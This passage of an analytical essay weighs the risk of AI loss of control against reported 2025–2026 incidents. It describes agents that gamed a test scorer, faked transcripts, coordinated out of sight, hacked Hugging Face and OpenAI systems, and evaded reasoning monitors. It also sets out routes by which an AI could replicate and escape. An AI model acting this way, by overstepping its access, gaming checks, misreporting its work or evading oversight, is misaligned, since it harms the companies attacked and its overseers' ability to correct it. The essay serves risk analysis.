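An AI system could also escape its developers without attacking anyone, through autonomous replication, which means making and maintaining copies of itself without human help. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by METR, a research group that tests AI capabilities, for the view that replication differs from other dangerous abilities because it lets AI operate beyond human oversight.

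*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) divides replication into exfiltration and adaptation. In exfiltration, the system copies its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to an outside server. In adaptation, it learns to operate in its new environment. It then has to obtain money and computing power, make more copies, and keep people from shutting them down.

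The individual steps of replication are fairly ordinary. According to the survey, tests METR reported in 2023 found that the language models GPT-4 and Claude could navigate websites to acquire computing resources and set up basic servers for running a model. They could also persuade a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Many people can do all of this, so replication doesn't obviously require superhuman ability. However, completing every step unaided while people try to stop the model is much harder than completing some of the steps in a test.

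A system's position also matters, because exfiltrating its weights is difficult if the developer guards them well and unnecessary if the developer publishes them. A system outside its developer's data centre starts with far less computing power than the copies in Karnofsky's calculation, which run on the hardware used for training.

Whether a population of copies grows depends on how quickly it can expand compared with how quickly people find it. If the copies earn enough each month to increase their number by a fraction *g*, and people then shut down a fraction *d*, the population is multiplied each month by

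(1 + *g*)(1 − *d*).

Suppose *g* is 20%. If people shut down 10% of the copies each month, the population grows by 8% a month and takes about seven and a half years to rise from a thousand to a million. If they shut down 20%, the population shrinks. The break-even point is about 17%. A small improvement in detection or in the copies' ability to hide could therefore decide the outcome. The copies' ability matters relative to the defenders', as Carlsmith says of hacking.

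The survey also warns that copies that earn more, avoid detection better or resist interference will replace the others, so selection could favour survival and spread over human values. It describes a "point of no return" after which people could not restore oversight. But selection requires differences between copies, and exact copies share the same weights. The differences would have to come from further training or from changes the systems made to themselves, both of which require more skill than copying.

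An AI that can copy itself might still be only the kind of self-replicating system that Carlsmith thought the world could live with. Copying would make the AI harder to destroy, which matters for whether a loss of control would be permanent, but the copies would still have to take power from governments and companies.

Preparation also affects the outcome. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants responded to a "robot insurgency". Their priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Faster analysis would raise *d*, and resilient infrastructure would make switching off compromised systems less disruptive.

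### Evidence about the abilities involved

Official assessments describe the abilities needed for loss of control relative to existing AI rather than to humans. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, this requires abilities "significantly surpassing those of current systems" and the use of those abilities to undermine control. A system could be far ahead of the AI of January 2025 and still be well below superintelligence.

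The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also doesn't specify a level of capability. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, lists the abilities to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the report that the systems available that February posed no immediate risk of loss of control. They said the evidence was insufficient to determine whether those systems' abilities and tendencies would develop into such a risk. They also found it hard to say how dangerous AI must become to justify mandatory safeguards, partly because abilities may combine in ways not yet understood. They leave policymakers to decide, among other things, how much access and permission to give AI systems, which concerns the position the systems are given more than their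 intelligence.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed the experiments more systematically. They chose 19 recent studies and assessed the evidence for eight properties that earlier writers had associated with loss of control. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered all of it, and used conditions that would generalise to the real world. They classed a study as speculative if it failed any of these criteria, regardless of its findings.

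They judged six of the properties "weakly plausible": agency, persuasion, self-preservation, strategic deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score performance) and goal misgeneralisation (pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work in training). They rated autonomous replication "speculative", because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions, and situational awareness (a system's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances) "weakly implausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean improbable.

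The verdict on situational awareness is compatible with Bengio and colleagues' report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, because a model can recognise a test without knowing much else about itself. Uuk and colleagues were concerned that some apparent self-knowledge was only memorised text. They also say that this verdict depends more than any other on how strictly one scores the studies, and that it could become "weakly plausible" with more generous scoring.

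The review could understate or overstate the danger. It covers models released up to mid-2025, so it can't show what newer ones can do. But the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, and striking positive results tend to attract more attention than negative ones. The reviewers also doubt that anyone could responsibly test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions, since that would mean letting a system try to escape. Strong evidence might therefore be missing even if the danger were real.

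None of the eight properties requires AI to surpass humans at everything. Nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine, so Uuk and colleagues don't claim that a system with all eight could escape control. Thorstad found much the same gap in Carlsmith's argument.

"Loss of control" can also mean much less than permanent disempowerment. Uuk and colleagues use it for cases in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Either definition could cover a severe incident that people end within a week. Uuk and colleagues cite a classification by Stix and others that separates such "bounded" cases from "strict"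 loss of control, in which the harm is severe and hard to stop. Only strict loss of control comes close to Carlsmith's fifth premise, which concerns nearly all of humanity, and it could still affect far fewer people.

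## What the behaviour of AI systems in 2025 and 2026 shows

By late 2026 AI companies had built systems that met or nearly met the three conditions in Carlsmith's definition of an APS system: advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. None was a superintelligence. People can therefore start to observe what Carlsmith's second, third and fourth premises describe, which he and his reviewers could only imagine.

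### Whether current systems meet the APS bar

The best evidence concerns hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, failed every time.

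The test was easier than AISI intended, because a setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start. AISI also tested versions without the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public models. A real attacker would have to get into the network first and avoid any security staff watching it. Expert human hackers might have broken into Zero Energy too, so success there doesn't prove that the models are better than the best human hackers.

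OpenAI's assessment is consistent with AISI's result. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, and in November it gave the two GPT-6.2 models the same rating, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Evidence about other abilities is weaker. Mowshowitz mentions a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, that someone produced with Anthropic's model Claude, but he hadn't yet examined it. Even a correct proof would give an AI little power by itself. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that AISI found models from OpenAI and Anthropic inclined to use social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access or information, but this is evidence more of inclination than of skill at persuasion.

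Planning and strategic awareness are easier to see. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents (copies of AI models that work on tasks by themselves) divided up work over several days and collected passwords that might be useful to the group. But they got in one another's way and misunderstood how OpenAI was scoring them. The researchers who investigated used other AI agents to read the evidence, and often found those agents unreliable. OpenAI says the GPT-6.2 models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. All these systems run on computers that people supply and can switch off.

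The newest models probably meet Carlsmith's definition, or come very close, because of their hacking ability. There is no sign that they meet the stricter threshold he preferred, at which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than people.

Someone who accepts this can treat the Possibility premise as nearly certain, which raises Carlsmith's total to about 7.9% if his other credences stay the same. It isn't clear that they should. Today's systems are at the weak end of the range covered by his 40% credence in disempowerment, but they arrived 44 years before his deadline, which rules out futures in which the first APS systems appear in the 2060s and have little time to improve. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, and if AI greatly speeds up AI research, it will matter less that Carlsmith's argument doesn't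 assume a fast takeoff. The early arrival is therefore a reason to raise the credence in disempowerment, though the way people and AI systems have behaved so far may be a reason to lower it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

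According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13, gained administrator control of part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems and had administrator access to one cluster of machines by July 19.

The agents' motive was to pass a test. Many of them had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Most agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they got them. METR thinks they attacked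 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That fits METR's account, but it isn't very reassuring, because the argument for instrumental convergence doesn't depend on malice. OpenAI says some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might help the group. By Carlsmith's definition, this was misaligned power-seeking, even though the agents were only pursuing a test score.

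The incident also bears on Thorstad's argument that an agent can recognise that power would be useful and still not seek it. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. Yet of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. So competing values restrained some agents but not most of them. Breaking into a company is still very far from disempowering humanity. OpenAI and METR had agreed that the investigation would not cover whether the agents would have done anything worse.

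### Coordination among the agents

Karnofsky only assumed that AI systems would coordinate against people. The July agents coordinated without a prior plan because they had the same problem and would all have benefited from a general way to fool the scorer. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but would give the group information. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time.

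This makes *c*, the chance that enough systems act together against people, look higher than one might have guessed in 2022. But the agents mostly came from two models by the same developer, and they shared a scorer. Systems from rival companies with different tasks would have less in common. Only a small fraction of the agents OpenAI launched took part, though many of the rest may never have found the board.

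The agents were also easy to manipulate. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. Such credulity helps a group form quickly, but people defending against a hostile group could also exploit it by posting false instructions.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several chances to stop this behaviour before the attack. The table combines its two accounts with METR's.

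| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not grasp the board's significance |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to the hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Agents overloaded an internal service, and staff found that they had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed known flaws and restarted the evaluations |
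| July 11–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| July 19–20 | An alert revealed agents inside OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected it to the attack |
| July 23–29 | No further attack reported | OpenAI shut down the main model and its relatives |

The first forbidden internet access that OpenAI has dated happened on May 26, 54 days before the alert of July 19. OpenAI acted within hours of the alert, but the attack on Hugging Face had already been over for six days. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, had stopped running around July 12, for reasons METR couldn't establish. The attack therefore ended partly because Hugging Face responded and partly for reasons that may have been unrelated to anyone noticing it.

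OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but hadn't applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. If that is right, people failed to use a method that would have worked. This is the kind of human failure that Carlsmith worried about in his lecture, and it happened without any AI system outwitting its overseers. It is also much easier to fix than having no working method.

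Some agents tampered with the evidence. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. The false entries were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. METR could not rule out more sophisticated tampering that it had missed. It used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse what a thousand agents did in a week.

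### Other incidents, and the position in 2023

The Hugging Face attack was one of several such incidents. Researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent reported in December 2025 that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026, in tests it had mistakenly connected to the internet. In one, a model looking for a fictional company reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

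In October about 40 agents probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI for administrators' credentials, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. The company Trajectory Labs had given them an impossible task and told them repeatedly never to give up. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. The instructions make the incident weaker evidence about what AI systems do when left to themselves, but people do give AI systems careless instructions.

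Nobody has a reliable count of such incidents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that companies and researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the month to August 7, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The numbers differ widely because they measure different things. A rising count may also partly reflect more use of AI agents and more attention to them.

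Far fewer examples were known in 2023. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but not the intention. She knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking outside simple demonstrations, and judged the evidence for its extreme forms "concerning but inconclusive". One explanation she considered for the lack of examples was that AI systems weren't yet capable or goal-directed enough.

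The events of 2026 support that explanation. The July attack began as specification gaming, an attempt to cheat on a test, and turned into power-seeking as the agents found that access and credentials would help. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. This evidence should raise credence in Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, on alignment difficulty and power-seeking, but only moderately, because the third compares dangerous systems with safe ones, which developers may not yet have tried hard enough to build.

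The fourth premise also concerns deployed systems, whereas the model that did most of the damage in July was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's usual software and instructions in the same test could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A defender of Carlsmith can answer that a system able to reach the outside world from a laboratory could do damage without being deployed.

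The damage is nowhere near Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes this warning while reporting on outages in November at Microsoft, an airline, a bank and the US aviation authority. Some people blamed AI for the outages, but investigators found ordinary technical faults. Even the attack Amodei fears would fall short of the threshold by itself, although the premise covers the combined damage from all such incidents.

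A large gap also remains between gaining access and keeping it. METR assessed agents inside four leading AI companies in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary of the findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them robust against people determined to shut them down. The models in that assessment were older than GPT-6 Astra, but the robustness they lacked is what the fifth premise most requires, and Zero Energy tested only whether a model could break in.

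A less alarming reading of the year is that the incidents exposed weak infrastructure, which human attackers could have exploited too. A security specialist argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that they should therefore not count solely as a failure of AI. In terms of Carlsmith's factors, the agents owed much of their success to position, because they ran on OpenAI's hardware, inside its network, and found passwords that people had left exposed online. But they also needed ability to discover software flaws that nobody had known about. Better security would remove much of the advantage they got from position and some of the advantage they got from ability.

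### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". It paused one stage of training for the models it planned to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it described as significant cost. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on September 20 a model in training got limited access to the internet despite the new restrictions, and that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. These pauses are evidence that AI companies can correct course after warnings. A company in a fierce race gave up weeks of work over incidents that cost a tiny fraction of a trillion dollars, which is not what one would expect from Soares's pessimism about warnings. But his prediction was mainly about governments and much larger disasters, so the pauses test it only partially.

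OpenAI has also built a system that it says can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That would have made little difference in July, when the delay was in noticing the problem and deciding to act. Under a new rule that addresses this delay more directly, staff should pause the activity for the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

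Outside scrutiny has increased too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to give four research organisations, including METR, access to its internal models and staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but says the agreement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

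OpenAI still released a more capable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, four months after the attack. In OpenAI's own tests, it showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI says the same kind of monitoring would have caught the July agents. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose its value where it matters most, though he accepts that for now monitors can still catch particular escape attempts if they see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. Developers' ability to keep correcting their models may depend on how quickly they find other methods.

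### How far past containment is a guide

Suppose people had contained all 80 of the incidents that California alleges. If each had the same independent chance *f* of escaping control, the probability of 80 successes in a row would be

(1 − *f*)^80.

The chance of 80 successes in a row is about 5% when *f* is 3.7%, so a perfect record would be fairly strong evidence that *f* is below 4%. It would not show that *f* is zero, because a run of 80 successes would still happen about a fifth of the time if *f* were 2%. At that rate, a second run of 80 incidents would have an 80% chance of including at least one failure, though that failure might be nothing like human disempowerment.

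The calculation also assumes that later incidents resemble earlier ones, but capability is the factor most likely to change. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it finished. A record of containing GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak evidence about containing GPT-6 Astra. The count also leaves out undetected incidents, which would tend to involve the systems best at hiding.

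The slow response in July does not show that correction will fail, because OpenAI had left its best monitoring switched off and the agents were not trying to outlast their test. On July 19, a different model found credentials that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access, which suggests that removing a determined group of agents could be hard. But no incident in 2026 tested whether people could remove agents that were trying to stay.
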